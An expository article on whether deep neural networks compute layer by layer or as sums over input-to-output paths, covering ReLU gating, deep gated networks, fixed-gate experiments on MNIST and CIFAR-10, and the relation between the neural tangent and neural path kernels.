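# Whether deep networks compute layer by layer or along paths: evidence from layer-permutation and constant-input experiments

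## What is the dispute between the layer picture and the path picture?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows, through many simple arithmetical steps arranged in layers. There are two common accounts of this process. In the layer picture, each layer builds more complex features out of those the previous layer produced, so an image-recognition network finds edges first, then shapes, then objects. In the path picture, the computation is best understood as a sum of contributions from a very large number of paths from input to output. Both accounts can fit the same arithmetic. The dispute is over whether the order of the layers matters, that is, whether a late layer depends on what particular earlier layers computed, and whether training builds one level of features on top of another.

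### Networks, gates and training

A network is built from units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each number by its own weight (an adjustable number), adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. A network's depth is its number of layers, a layer's width is its number of units, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The non-linear function is essential because, without it, a chain of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum.

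The most important function in this dispute is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. ReLU can also be read as a switch, and *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) writes it as the incoming sum times a gate, $f(z) = z \cdot G(z)$, where $G(z)$ is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, but which gates are on depends on the input, so each image activates its own sub-network.

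A network's weights start out random, and training improves them by gradient descent. For a small batch of examples with known answers, the computer works out how much the error would rise or fall if each weight grew by a tiny amount. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards, researchers measure the test accuracy, which is the share of images not used in training that the network gets right. Most of the experiments in this dispute test whether that accuracy falls.

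Three collections of small images recur in those experiments. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, offers it as a set for trying out methods with little preparation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 pixels on a side, and its ten classes include airplanes, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, with only 500 training images for each, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Random guessing therefore scores about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three, and good results on it are weak evidence about depth because telling a 3 from a 7 may not require several levels of features.

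For images, engineers mostly use convolutional networks. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the layer below. All the units in a "feature map" share the same weights, so the map detects the same pattern wherever it occurs. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring values, often by keeping only the largest. In a plain convolutional network, such as VGG, each layer feeds only the next, so data must pass through every layer in order.

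Residual networks add a way round. Their building unit is the residual block, a short run of layers that adds its output to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Here $f_i$ is what the block computes, and the bare term $y_{i-1}$ is the skip connection, which lets information bypass the block. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is also a stack of residual blocks. It keeps a vector for each position in the text. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, feed-forward blocks work on each position alone, and both add their result to the vector they started from. Experiments that delete or reorder the blocks of an image network therefore have close counterparts in language models.

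### The layer picture

The idea of a hierarchy of features is older than deep learning and comes from the study of animal vision. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that they responded to lines at specific angles, as *Wider Than the Sky* describes. They distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell responds to an edge of the right orientation in the right place within its receptive field, the part of the scene in which light affects the cell. A complex cell responds to the same orientation over a range of positions; *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* gives the full criteria. A natural hypothesis was that complex cells get their input from simple cells, and that further stages assemble edges into shapes. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit,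 Wilber and Belongie, 2016) traces this scheme from an early neural network called the Neocognitron, through later hand-designed vision systems, to convolutional networks.

The best-known statement of the layer picture for deep learning is in a *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). They wrote that the first layer "typically" detects edges at particular places and angles, the second finds motifs made of edges, the third "may" combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the same three researchers wrote that they believed deep networks excel because features in one layer combine in many ways into more abstract features in the next. Other papers state the hierarchy without these hedges. For example, *LAYA* (2025), a paper on a method for combining the outputs of all layers, presents it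 as background in its survey of earlier work.

The evidence people most often have in mind is a set of images from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and looked for what activated its hidden units. They picked one strong activation, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards, undoing the pooling, applying the ReLU and filtering with the transposed weights until they reached the pixels. The resulting image shows the structure in the photograph that caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map in their sample. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns, layer 4 to more class-specific features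 such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. During training, the features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50.

This is good evidence about what units at different depths respond to, but weaker evidence about how the network uses them. A unit in layer 4 that fires at dogs' faces may not depend on corner units in layer 2, and Zeiler and Fergus did not remove or move any layer of the trained network to test whether later layers would fail without it. The order in which the features settled fits the idea of learning from the bottom up, but the upper layers could also have been slower for some other reason.

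Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They argue that supporters of the hierarchical view have not produced a single example in which a network learns, on its own, the hierarchy present in the data. According to the paper, supporters have only proved that deep networks can represent certain functions far more compactly than shallow ones, not that gradient descent finds those representations.

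### The path picture

A path is a route from one input to the output through one unit in each layer. A toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output has $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ of them. A path contributes to the output only when every gate along it is on, and for a ReLU network the contributions of all the paths add up to the output exactly. In a residual network one can also count in blocks, and then a path is a choice of which blocks to enter and which to skip. (Some authors, among them Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, use "path" for the sequence of representations an input passes through from layer to layer, which is a different idea.)

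Two groups independently adopted the path picture for different kinds of network. Veit and colleagues studied residual networks, in which each block can be entered or skipped. A network with $n$ blocks therefore has $2^n$ paths, so one of theirs, with 54 blocks, has about 18 quadrillion. They argued that these paths do not strongly depend on one another and that the network behaves like an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined. They based this on experiments in which deleting or reordering blocks of trained networks often did little damage. In their view, residual networks need not follow the traditional progression from simple features to complex ones.

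Lakshminarayanan and Singh started from the ReLU gate instead and drew broader conclusions. In 2020 they reported that almost everything a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. They found this by splitting the network into two halves, one that produces the gates and one that holds separate weights, which those gates switch on and off. In *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021), they wrote that the half holding the weights "learns path-by-path and not layer-by-layer". As evidence, they showed that this half could learn about as well when they permuted its layers and gave it a vector of ones in place of the image. They found such results hard to reconcile with the common view that layers build up sophisticated structure from the input.

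Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, conclude that searching the hidden layers of the weight network for visually meaningful features is pointless, and that anyone who wants to know what a gated network has learned should study its gates. If they are right, much work on understanding networks has studied the wrong part of the network. Lorik and colleagues then treat each path as a very simple "expert" responsible for one region of possible inputs. They reject both the layer picture and a rival theory in which networks learn no features at all.

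### Three claims that can come apart

The term "path picture" covers several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The *descriptive claim* is that a network's output can be written exactly as a sum over paths. For ReLU networks, with paths that run through single units, this is a theorem, and nobody in the dispute denies it. The claim needs more care when the pieces are whole blocks, because blocks are non-linear, so $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ generally differs from $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the error that results from treating each combination of blocks as a path. The study took a trained residual network with eight blocks, switched the blocks on and off in all 256 combinations for each of 10,000 photographs, and added up the 256 outputs. The total was about 79 times too large, and its top class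 matched the full network's for only 0.6% of the photographs. This does not refute the formula of Veit and colleagues, who had not proposed that sum, but it shows that switching off some blocks does not isolate a path or its contribution to the output.

The *dependence claim* is that later layers do not need the specific results of particular earlier layers. It does not follow from the descriptive claim, and VGG is the clearest example. Veit and colleagues point out that an ordinary network like VGG can be unraveled into paths through single units, but when they deleted any one layer of a trained 15-layer VGG network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to chance. Whether a gate in the tenth layer is on depends on the numbers that arrive from the ninth, so every term in the sum over paths depends on the earlier layers.

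The *learning claim* is that training adjusts a network path by path rather than layer by layer. Taken literally, it cannot be right, because gradient descent changes weights and paths share weights. For example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with four hidden layers of 128 units. It has about 150,000 weights, but about 210 billion paths lead to each of its ten outputs. A small change to one weight between two hidden layers changes the weight product of nearly 13 million of the paths to each output at once. (Shared weights are also why *On residual network depth* (2025) calls the comparison with an ensemble influential but inexact.) Lakshminarayanan and Singh know this, and in their own equations the weights change and the paths change as a result. In 2021 they stated the claim flatly, in the words quoted earlier, but also more cautiously, writing that it is "useful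 to think" of the learning in the weight network as going path by path. A fair reading is that what the weights can learn depends on which paths the gates open for which inputs, and very little on the order of the layers.

Even on that reading, the learning claim is independent of the other two. Before ReLUs made it unnecessary, researchers often trained deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learned to reconstruct the input, the second learned to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. If a network of ReLU units is trained this way, it is still an exact sum over paths, even though it was trained layer by layer. An engineer could also build a residual network by training one block, freezing it, and then training the next to correct the remaining error, where each block takes only the original image as input. No block uses another's output, so the dependence claim holds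 and any two blocks could be swapped without effect, even though the network was again trained one layer at a time.

A network might also learn equally well with its layers in any order and still, once trained, rely completely on the order it was trained in. Similarly, a driver could learn with a car's pedals in either arrangement but would still crash if someone later swapped them. Permuting layers before training lets the weights adapt to the new order, while reordering them after training does not, so the two experiments test different claims.

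## How can a layered network be written as a sum over paths?

Each ReLU can be written as $f(z) = z \cdot G(z)$, where the gate $G(z)$ is either 0 or 1. For any given input, the network then contains only sums and products, so multiplying out the brackets turns it into one long sum. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is small enough to expand by hand.

### A worked example

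The input is $(1, 2)$. Hidden unit A has weights $(1, 1)$, so its sum is $1 + 2 = 3$ and its gate is on. Hidden unit B has weights $(1, -1)$, so its sum is $1 - 2 = -1$ and its gate is off. The output weights are 2 for A and 5 for B. In the layered calculation, A passes on 3, B passes on 0, and the output is $2 \times 3 + 5 \times 0 = 6$.

For the path calculation, write the same output with its gates showing:

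$$\hat{y} = 2\,G_A\,(x_1 + x_2) + 5\,G_B\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Multiplying out gives four terms, one for each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the product of the weights on a path its *path value*, and the product of the gates its *path activity*, which is 1 if all the gates are on and 0 if any is off. Their *neural path feature* is the input at the start of the path times the path activity. Each path contributes its feature times its value to the output.

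| Path | Activity | Feature | Value | Contribution | Contribution with ones as input, gates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ → A → output | 1 | 1 | $1 \times 2 = 2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ → A → output | 1 | 2 | $1 \times 2 = 2$ | 4 | 2 |
| $x_1$ → B → output | 0 | 0 | $1 \times 5 = 5$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ → B → output | 0 | 0 | $-1 \times 5 = -5$ | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 4 |

The contributions add up to 6, as before. The last column replaces both inputs with 1 but keeps the gates that $(1, 2)$ produced, and the output becomes 4. Each feature is now just the activity, so the original input affects the output only through the gates. The input $(3, 5)$ also switches A on and B off, so it also gives 4 here, although its ordinary output is 16.

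### The general formula

Depth adds nothing new except longer products. Let $h^{(1)}_j$ be the output of unit $j$ in the first hidden layer. Unit $k$ in the second hidden layer then has the output

$$h^{(2)}_k = G^{(2)}_k \sum_j w^{(2)}_{kj}\, h^{(1)}_j = \sum_j \sum_i x_i \; G^{(1)}_j G^{(2)}_k \; w^{(1)}_{ji} w^{(2)}_{kj}$$

Every further layer multiplies each term by one more weight and one more gate, and adds a sum over one more choice of unit. Lorik and colleagues turn this step into a proof by induction. For a network with $d$ layers of weights, and so $d-1$ hidden layers, the result is

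$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{p} \underbrace{x_{\text{start}(p)} \prod_{l=1}^{d-1} G_l(x, p)}_{\text{feature}} \; \underbrace{\prod_{l=1}^{d} w_l(p)}_{\text{value}}$$

where $G_l(x,p)$ is the gate that path $p$ meets in hidden layer $l$ and $w_l(p)$ is the weight it crosses in layer $l$ of the weights. If one lists all the features in one long vector and all the values in another, the output is the inner product of the two.

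A path can start at any of $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and has a free choice among $w$ units in each hidden layer, so there are $d_{\text{in}} \times w^{d-1}$ paths to each output. For the MNIST network of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, with 784 input pixels and four hidden layers of 128 units, the formula gives the 210 billion mentioned earlier:

$$784 \times 128^4 = 210{,}453{,}397{,}504$$

A fifth hidden layer would add only 16,384 weights but would raise the number of paths to 27 trillion. Most paths are inactive for any one image. If half the units in each of the four existing hidden layers are on, one path in sixteen is active, which still leaves 13 billion. The layered calculation gives the same output with about 150,000 multiplications, so the path sum is useful only for reasoning about what the network does.

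*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) described a ReLU network as a polynomial in its weights before the current vocabulary came into use. The polynomial has one term per path, and terms switch on and off as the input or the weights vary. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the formula to most parts of modern image networks. A bias, which is a constant that a unit adds to its sum, acts as an extra input fixed at 1, where additional paths start. A convolutional layer is an ordinary layer in which many weights are zero and many others are equal. A max-pooling unit acts as another gate, letting a path through only if it arrives from the largest of the pooled values. Skip connections create shorter paths. The framework does not cover the attention blocks of transformers.

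### What the identity settles

Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove the identity for arbitrary weights, so it holds as exactly for a network with random weights as for one trained to recognise digits. The identity establishes the descriptive claim, but because it holds whatever the weights are, it cannot count as evidence for the dependence claim or the learning claim.

Writing a network as a sum over paths does not require ReLUs. Any function with $f(0) = 0$ equals $z$ times $f(z)/z$, so one can also expand a network of such units into paths, with gates that can take values other than 0 and 1. A ReLU's gate has only two settings and usually doesn't switch when the input changes a little. In the worked example, the output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ as long as A is on and B is off. With both on it is $7x_1 - 3x_2$, with only B on it is $5x_1 - 5x_2$, and with both off it is zero. *Convexity in ReLU Neural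 Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that around any input where no gate is about to switch, the network is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

So the sum is linear only when the gates are fixed, and the same restriction applies when the weights change. Verbockhaven (2026) recalls in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* that, for a fixed set of inputs and almost any starting weights, the outputs are a linear function of the path values as long as the weights stay close to where they started. A larger step flips some gates, and then a different linear function applies. Training goes through many such changes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe the path values as changing continuously during training, while the features jump whenever a gate switches for at least one training example.

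### Why the paths are not independent

The 210 billion terms in the sum are not separate small models, for two reasons that matter for different claims.

Paths share weights, so their values constrain one another. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, illustrate this with the smallest case, a single hidden unit with two inputs and two outputs. Its four path values are $w_1w_3$, $w_1w_4$, $w_2w_3$ and $w_2w_4$, and the last always equals the second times the third divided by the first. If the first three are 2, 6 and 5, the fourth has to be 15. They prove that the number of path values one can choose freely is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit subtracts one because doubling all the weights into it and halving all those out of it leaves every path value unchanged. Verbockhaven gives a simpler proof that covers any ReLU network without loops. For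 the MNIST network, leaving biases aside, the formula gives $150{,}784 - 512 = 150{,}272$ free values for the 2.1 trillion paths to the ten outputs combined, or about one for every 14 million paths.

This measures how far the learning claim is from being literally true. Meng and colleagues designed a training method that comes closer to making it true. It picks out a set of independent paths, computes how the error would respond to the value of each, adjusts those values, and then converts the result back into weights. The method beat ordinary gradient descent on their image benchmarks. But ordinary gradient descent has no such conversion step, so the method's success doesn't show that standard training already works path by path.

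The gates tie paths together more tightly. A gate in the second hidden layer is on when $\sum_j w^{(2)}_{kj} h^{(1)}_j$ is positive, and that sum runs over every unit in the first hidden layer, including those outside the path. Gates in later layers depend on the layer before them in the same way. The formula makes this easy to miss because a path's activity is a product of gates and its value is a product of weights, and neither product depends on the order of its factors. The network's layered structure enters only through the calculation that decides whether each gate $G_l(x,p)$ is on.

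Drawing each unit's boundary makes this structure visible. The boundary is the set of inputs at which the unit's sum is zero and its gate switches. With two inputs, the boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line. A later unit receives the outputs of earlier ones, so its boundary bends wherever an earlier unit switches. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with three units in the first layer and one in the second, where the second-layer boundary is a closed ring of six line segments. Such boundaries can cross themselves or consist of separate pieces.

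*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proved that, for almost all fully connected networks that meet a mild condition, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and only one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. The order of the layers is therefore a property of the function the network computes, and an outsider can often recover it from inputs and outputs alone. The paper's experiments recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. This makes it hard to infer the dependence claim from the path sum, but it does not refute the claim in practice, because the theorem covers untrained networks as well as trained ones, and a boundary may bend so slightly that ignoring the bend would barely reduce accuracy.

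Some early theory treated the paths as independent. Choromanska and colleagues wanted to apply known results about spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets, to the error of a neural network. To do so, they gave every path its own random input and made every path equally likely to be active, whatever the input was. They called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and acknowledged strong dependencies in real networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, explained that the assumptions are unrealistic because they imply that paths do not share inputs and that the data do not affect which paths are active.

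It is worth following the second implication through. If each path were active with probability $\rho$ regardless of the input, the average output would be

$$\rho \sum_p x_{\text{start}(p)}\, v(p)$$

which is a linear function of the input, the same one (up to the factor $\rho$) that a network with every gate permanently on would compute. Kawaguchi, who kept a weaker version of the assumption, used this very step to carry results about linear networks over to ReLU networks. So the dependence of the gates on the input is not a complication that one can average away; it is the source of everything a ReLU network can do beyond a weighted sum. Lorik and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same five-layer convolutional design. The ReLU network reached 72.2% test accuracy, and the one with every gate held on reached 40.8%.

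### Paths as simple experts

In a classic mixture of experts, several models each make a prediction, and a gating model decides which of them to use for a given input. The experts are usually neural networks in their own right. Lorik and colleagues turn this around and describe a single ReLU network as a mixture of a vast number of very simple experts:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{\pi} f_\pi(x)\, g_\pi(x)$$

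Here $\pi$ is a choice of one hidden unit in each layer, $f_\pi(x)$ is 1 if all the gates on that route are on and 0 otherwise, and $g_\pi(x)$ is a linear function of the input. This is the same path sum, grouped so that each expert combines all the paths that differ only in which input they start from. The MNIST network has $128^4$, or about 268 million, experts for each output.

The worked example has two experts. Expert A predicts $2x_1 + 2x_2$ wherever $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, and expert B predicts $5x_1 - 5x_2$ wherever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. Where their regions overlap, the network adds the predictions, so its output for the input $(2, 1)$ is $6 + 5 = 11$. If we replace the input values with ones but keep the gates set by the original input, each expert's prediction becomes a constant, 4 for A and 0 for B. The network's output then depends only on which experts the original input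 switches on.

Lorik and colleagues argue that these regions are better objects of study than the small pieces on which the network is linear, because each piece corresponds to a complete pattern of gates and there are far more conceivable patterns than paths. With 512 hidden units there are $2^{512}$ conceivable patterns, though only a tiny fraction ever occur. The comparison with a mixture of experts is loose. The experts share their weights, since a separate set for each of 268 million experts would be unmanageable. The gating model is also no simpler than the network itself, because deciding whether an expert applies requires running all the layers up to its last gate.

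As a result, an expert's region can have a strange shape. With one hidden layer, it is always everything on one side of a straight boundary. Lorik and colleagues give a deeper example with a single input number $x$, in which one path is active for $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5, inactive after that, and active again between 2.5 and 3.5. One way to get this region is to have four first-layer units that compute the ReLU of $x$, $x-1$, $x-2$ and $x-3$, and a second-layer unit with the sum

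$$z = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-3) - 0.5$$

As $x$ grows from zero, this sum rises to 0.5 at $x = 1$, drops to $-0.5$ at $x = 2$, rises back to 0.5 at $x = 3$ and then keeps falling. The path through the first of the four units and this second-layer unit is active on exactly the two stretches in the example. If we delete the unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is not on this path, the sum is positive for every $x$ above 0.5, so the path is active throughout that range, including the gap between the two stretches. Removing one set of paths has therefore changed when another path is active, even though they share no first-layer hidden unit.

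The regions can also be unstable. In a second example from the same paper, with two inputs, a path is active on the right half of the plane, but when one parameter changes sign, the region shrinks abruptly to the upper right quarter, however small the parameter is. This can happen because a later unit's sum can be exactly zero over a whole area where the units feeding it are off, so a tiny change can switch that unit on or off throughout the area. Lorik and colleagues concede that all this makes the experts of a ReLU network hard to interpret, so they turn to deep linearly gated networks, in which every path is active on a single convex region.

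## What can be learned when a network's gates are separated from its weights?

In a ReLU network, the same weights do two jobs. They decide whether a unit's gate is on, and they set the number the unit passes on if it is. When training improves the network, it is therefore hard to tell which job it improved. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, separated the two by giving each unit one set of weights $u$ for the gate and another, $w$, for the value:

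$$g(x) = \mathbf{1}[u \cdot x > 0]\;(w \cdot x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. They called this a gated linear unit. Gradient descent cannot train $u$, because a tiny change in $u$ almost never flips the gate, so the output almost never changes. So they chose each $u$ at random, kept it fixed and trained only $w$.

With one hidden layer, training then amounts to linear regression on randomly gated copies of the input. Fiat and colleagues proved that such a network can memorise $m$ suitably spread-out examples of $d$ numbers each with roughly $m/d$ units, which is close to the minimum. The best comparable guarantee for ReLU networks at the time required roughly $m^2/d$ units. The proofs cover only memorisation with a single hidden layer, and Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems, sharing weights between the gates and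 the rest of the network moves training in a better direction.

### How a deep gated network works

Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended the idea to any number of layers and found a way to use learned gates. Their deep gated network (DGN) consists of two networks with the same layout but separate weights. The DGN processes a single image as follows.

1. The image enters the gating network, an ordinary ReLU network, which sets a gate of 1 or 0 for each of its hidden units.
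2. The image also enters the weight network, where each hidden unit computes a sum with its own weights. (In some later experiments a vector of ones takes the place of the image here.)
3. Each unit in the weight network multiplies its sum by the gate of the unit in the same position in the gating network. The gates of a whole layer thus act as a mask of zeros and ones.
4. The last layer of the weight network gives the answer.

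In the worked example from the previous section, the input $(1, 2)$ switched unit A on and unit B off. Suppose those gates now control a weight network in which A has weights $(1, -2)$ and an output weight of 3. A's sum is $1 - 4 = -3$. An ordinary ReLU would turn this into zero, but the gate comes from the other network and is on, so A passes on $-3$ and the output is $-9$. The weight network's own sums don't affect which of its units are active. For any one input it is therefore a linear network with some units removed, and all the non-linearity comes from the gates. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) relies on the same property in a related design, the gated deep linear network, where the known equations for how linear networks train apply once the gating is set.

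There are two main ways to train a DGN, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set out in full. With *pre-trained gates*, they first train the gating network by itself as an ordinary image classifier. They then freeze it, start the weight network from new random weights and train only that, with hard gates of 0 or 1. In *standalone training*, both halves start from random weights and learn together from the errors of the weight network's output. Hard gates would block this, for the reason Fiat and colleagues ran into, so the gates become soft:

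$$G(q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta q}}$$

where $q$ is the unit's sum in the gating network. With $\beta = 10$, a sum of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.993 and a sum of $-0.5$ gives 0.007, so most gates are nearly on or off, but a small change in the gating weights now has some effect on the output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 100, found 4 to 10 suitable and used 10 throughout. The experiments of 2020 used 4.

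### The fixed-gate experiment of 2020

Freezing the gates lets researchers test how good a given set of gates is. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared gates from an untrained gating network with gates from a trained one. For each set of gates, they trained a new weight network until it classified nearly all the training images correctly. Their main network for CIFAR-10 had four convolutional layers of 64 to 128 feature maps, followed by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over the whole image, and a fully connected layer of 256 units.

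They also compared these results with an infinitely wide network. Nobody can build one, but *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute its predictions exactly. Each weight in such a network barely changes during training, so the gates stay essentially as random as they were at the start. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The kernel row gives the best result from Arora and colleagues for each type of network, and the other rows are averages over five runs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

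| | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, no pooling | CIFAR-10, global average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed gates | 96.02 | 64.86 | 67.09 |
| Infinite-width kernel | – | 66.03 | 77.43 |
| Both halves trained together | 98.22 | 69.45 | 77.12 |
| Learned fixed gates | 97.82 | 71.40 | 79.68 |
| Ordinary ReLU network | 98.14 | 72.43 | 80.32 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh based their argument on the last column. Arora and colleagues had found that ordinary convolutional networks with pooling usually beat their infinitely wide counterparts by 5 or 6 points, and had left the reason as an open problem. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that this advantage comes from learning the gates, not from finite width itself. The finite network with random fixed gates does about 10 points worse than the kernel, while a network of the same size with learned gates does better than the kernel.

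Their claim that "almost all" the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates is based on the same column. When they kept the trained network's gates but trained new weights from scratch, they lost only 0.64 points. Replacing random gates with learned ones closes 95% of the gap between the random-gate network and the ordinary one. The figure is 86% without pooling and 85% on MNIST.

A follow-up experiment saved the gates of an ordinary network at six points during 60 passes through the training data and trained a fresh weight network on each set. Accuracy rose with each later set, from about 72% with gates from the tenth pass to 79.43% with gates from the sixtieth, so the gates improve gradually throughout training.

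The evidence that learned gates are far better than random ones is strong, because the three finite networks with fixed or ordinary gates rank in the same order for every architecture and training method in the study. The comparison with the kernel is less exact, because the 77.43% comes from an 11-layer network trained with a different measure of error, not from the network of Lakshminarayanan and Singh. This probably matters little, since the kernels for four and six layers reached 75.93% and 76.73%, which also lie between the accuracies for random and learned gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh also recorded the best test accuracy within each run, which slightly raises all their networks' results but should hardly affect the order.

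The claim that the gates hold "almost all the information" is harder to accept as it stands. Random gates with trained weights reach 67% on a task where guessing gives 10%, so training the weights alone achieves a great deal. The gates account for nearly all of the further improvement that an ordinary network makes. On MNIST, that improvement is only about two points, which helps to reconcile the result with the work of Fiat and colleagues, who found random gates sufficient. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, Fiat and colleagues tested their idea with one hidden layer on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, where ReLU networks were only marginally better.

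The gating network's trained weights still matter even if information is "stored in the gates", because those weights produce the gates. Once trained, the gates may come close to revealing an image's class. Lakshminarayanan and Singh cite a 2014 finding by Srivastava and colleagues that images of the same class activate much more similar sub-networks than images of different classes do. A new weight network may then need to learn little more than which sub-networks correspond to which class.

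### The neural tangent kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh used the theory of infinitely wide networks to analyze what a weight network can learn from a given set of gates. That theory describes training through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

Suppose the network makes an error $e$ on the image $x'$, and a training step corrects it slightly. Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta\, e\, \nabla \hat{y}(x')$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\nabla \hat{y}(x')$ lists how much the output for $x'$ would change per unit change in each weight. This step also changes the output for any other image $x$, by approximately

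$$-\eta\, e\, \langle \nabla \hat{y}(x), \nabla \hat{y}(x') \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when correcting the network on one image strongly affects its answer on the other.

The NTK changes during training in a network of ordinary size, but it stays constant in the limit of infinite width, which makes training simple enough to solve. The trained network then performs what statisticians call kernel regression: its prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images, with coefficients chosen to fit the training answers. Arora and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network makes almost exactly the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK,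 provided the network's initial outputs are small. So for very wide networks, anything that leaves the NTK unchanged also leaves the result of training unchanged.

### The neural path kernel

The neural path kernel (NPK) measures similarity through paths instead of gradients. It is the inner product of the two inputs' neural path features:

$$\text{NPK}(x, x') = \sum_p x_{\text{start}(p)}\, x'_{\text{start}(p)}\, A(x,p)\, A(x',p)$$

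where $A(x,p)$ is the path's activity, 1 or 0. Only paths that are active for both inputs count. In a fully connected network, each input number feeds every unit in the first hidden layer, so the same number of shared active paths starts from each. Calling that number the *overlap*, one can take it out of the sum:

$$\text{NPK}(x, x') = \langle x, x' \rangle \cdot \text{overlap}(x, x')$$

The similarity of two images is therefore the similarity of their pixels multiplied by the number of paths they share.

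The main theorem of Lakshminarayanan and Singh is that, for fixed gates, the two kernels agree up to a constant. It concerns a fully connected DGN with $d$ layers of weights and $w$ units in each hidden layer. Each weight in the weight network starts at $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, independently of the other weights and of the gates, and $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$. Then, as $w$ goes to infinity,

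$$\text{NTK}(x, x') \to d\, \sigma^{2(d-1)} \cdot \text{NPK}(x, x')$$

The worked example is small enough to see why. The input $(1,2)$ switches on only unit A, while $(2,1)$ switches on both A and B. The overlap is 1, because A is the only unit on for both, and the NPK is $(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) \times 1 = 4$. Now let the weight network have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ into A and $v$ out of it. Through A, the outputs for the two inputs are $v(w_1 + 2w_2)$ and $v(2w_1 + w_2)$. The weights of B drop out, since changing them has no effect on the output for $(1,2)$. Multiplying the two derivatives for each of A's weights and adding up gives the NTK:

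$$2v^2 + 2v^2 + (w_1 + 2w_2)(2w_1 + w_2) = 4v^2 + 2w_1^2 + 2w_2^2 + 5w_1w_2$$

Every squared weight equals $\sigma^2$, so this is $8\sigma^2 + 5w_1w_2$. The first term is what the theorem gives, since $d = 2$ and $2 \times \sigma^2 \times 4 = 8\sigma^2$. The second term comes from pairs of different paths. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. It is large in this tiny network, but a wide network has many such terms, and they nearly cancel.

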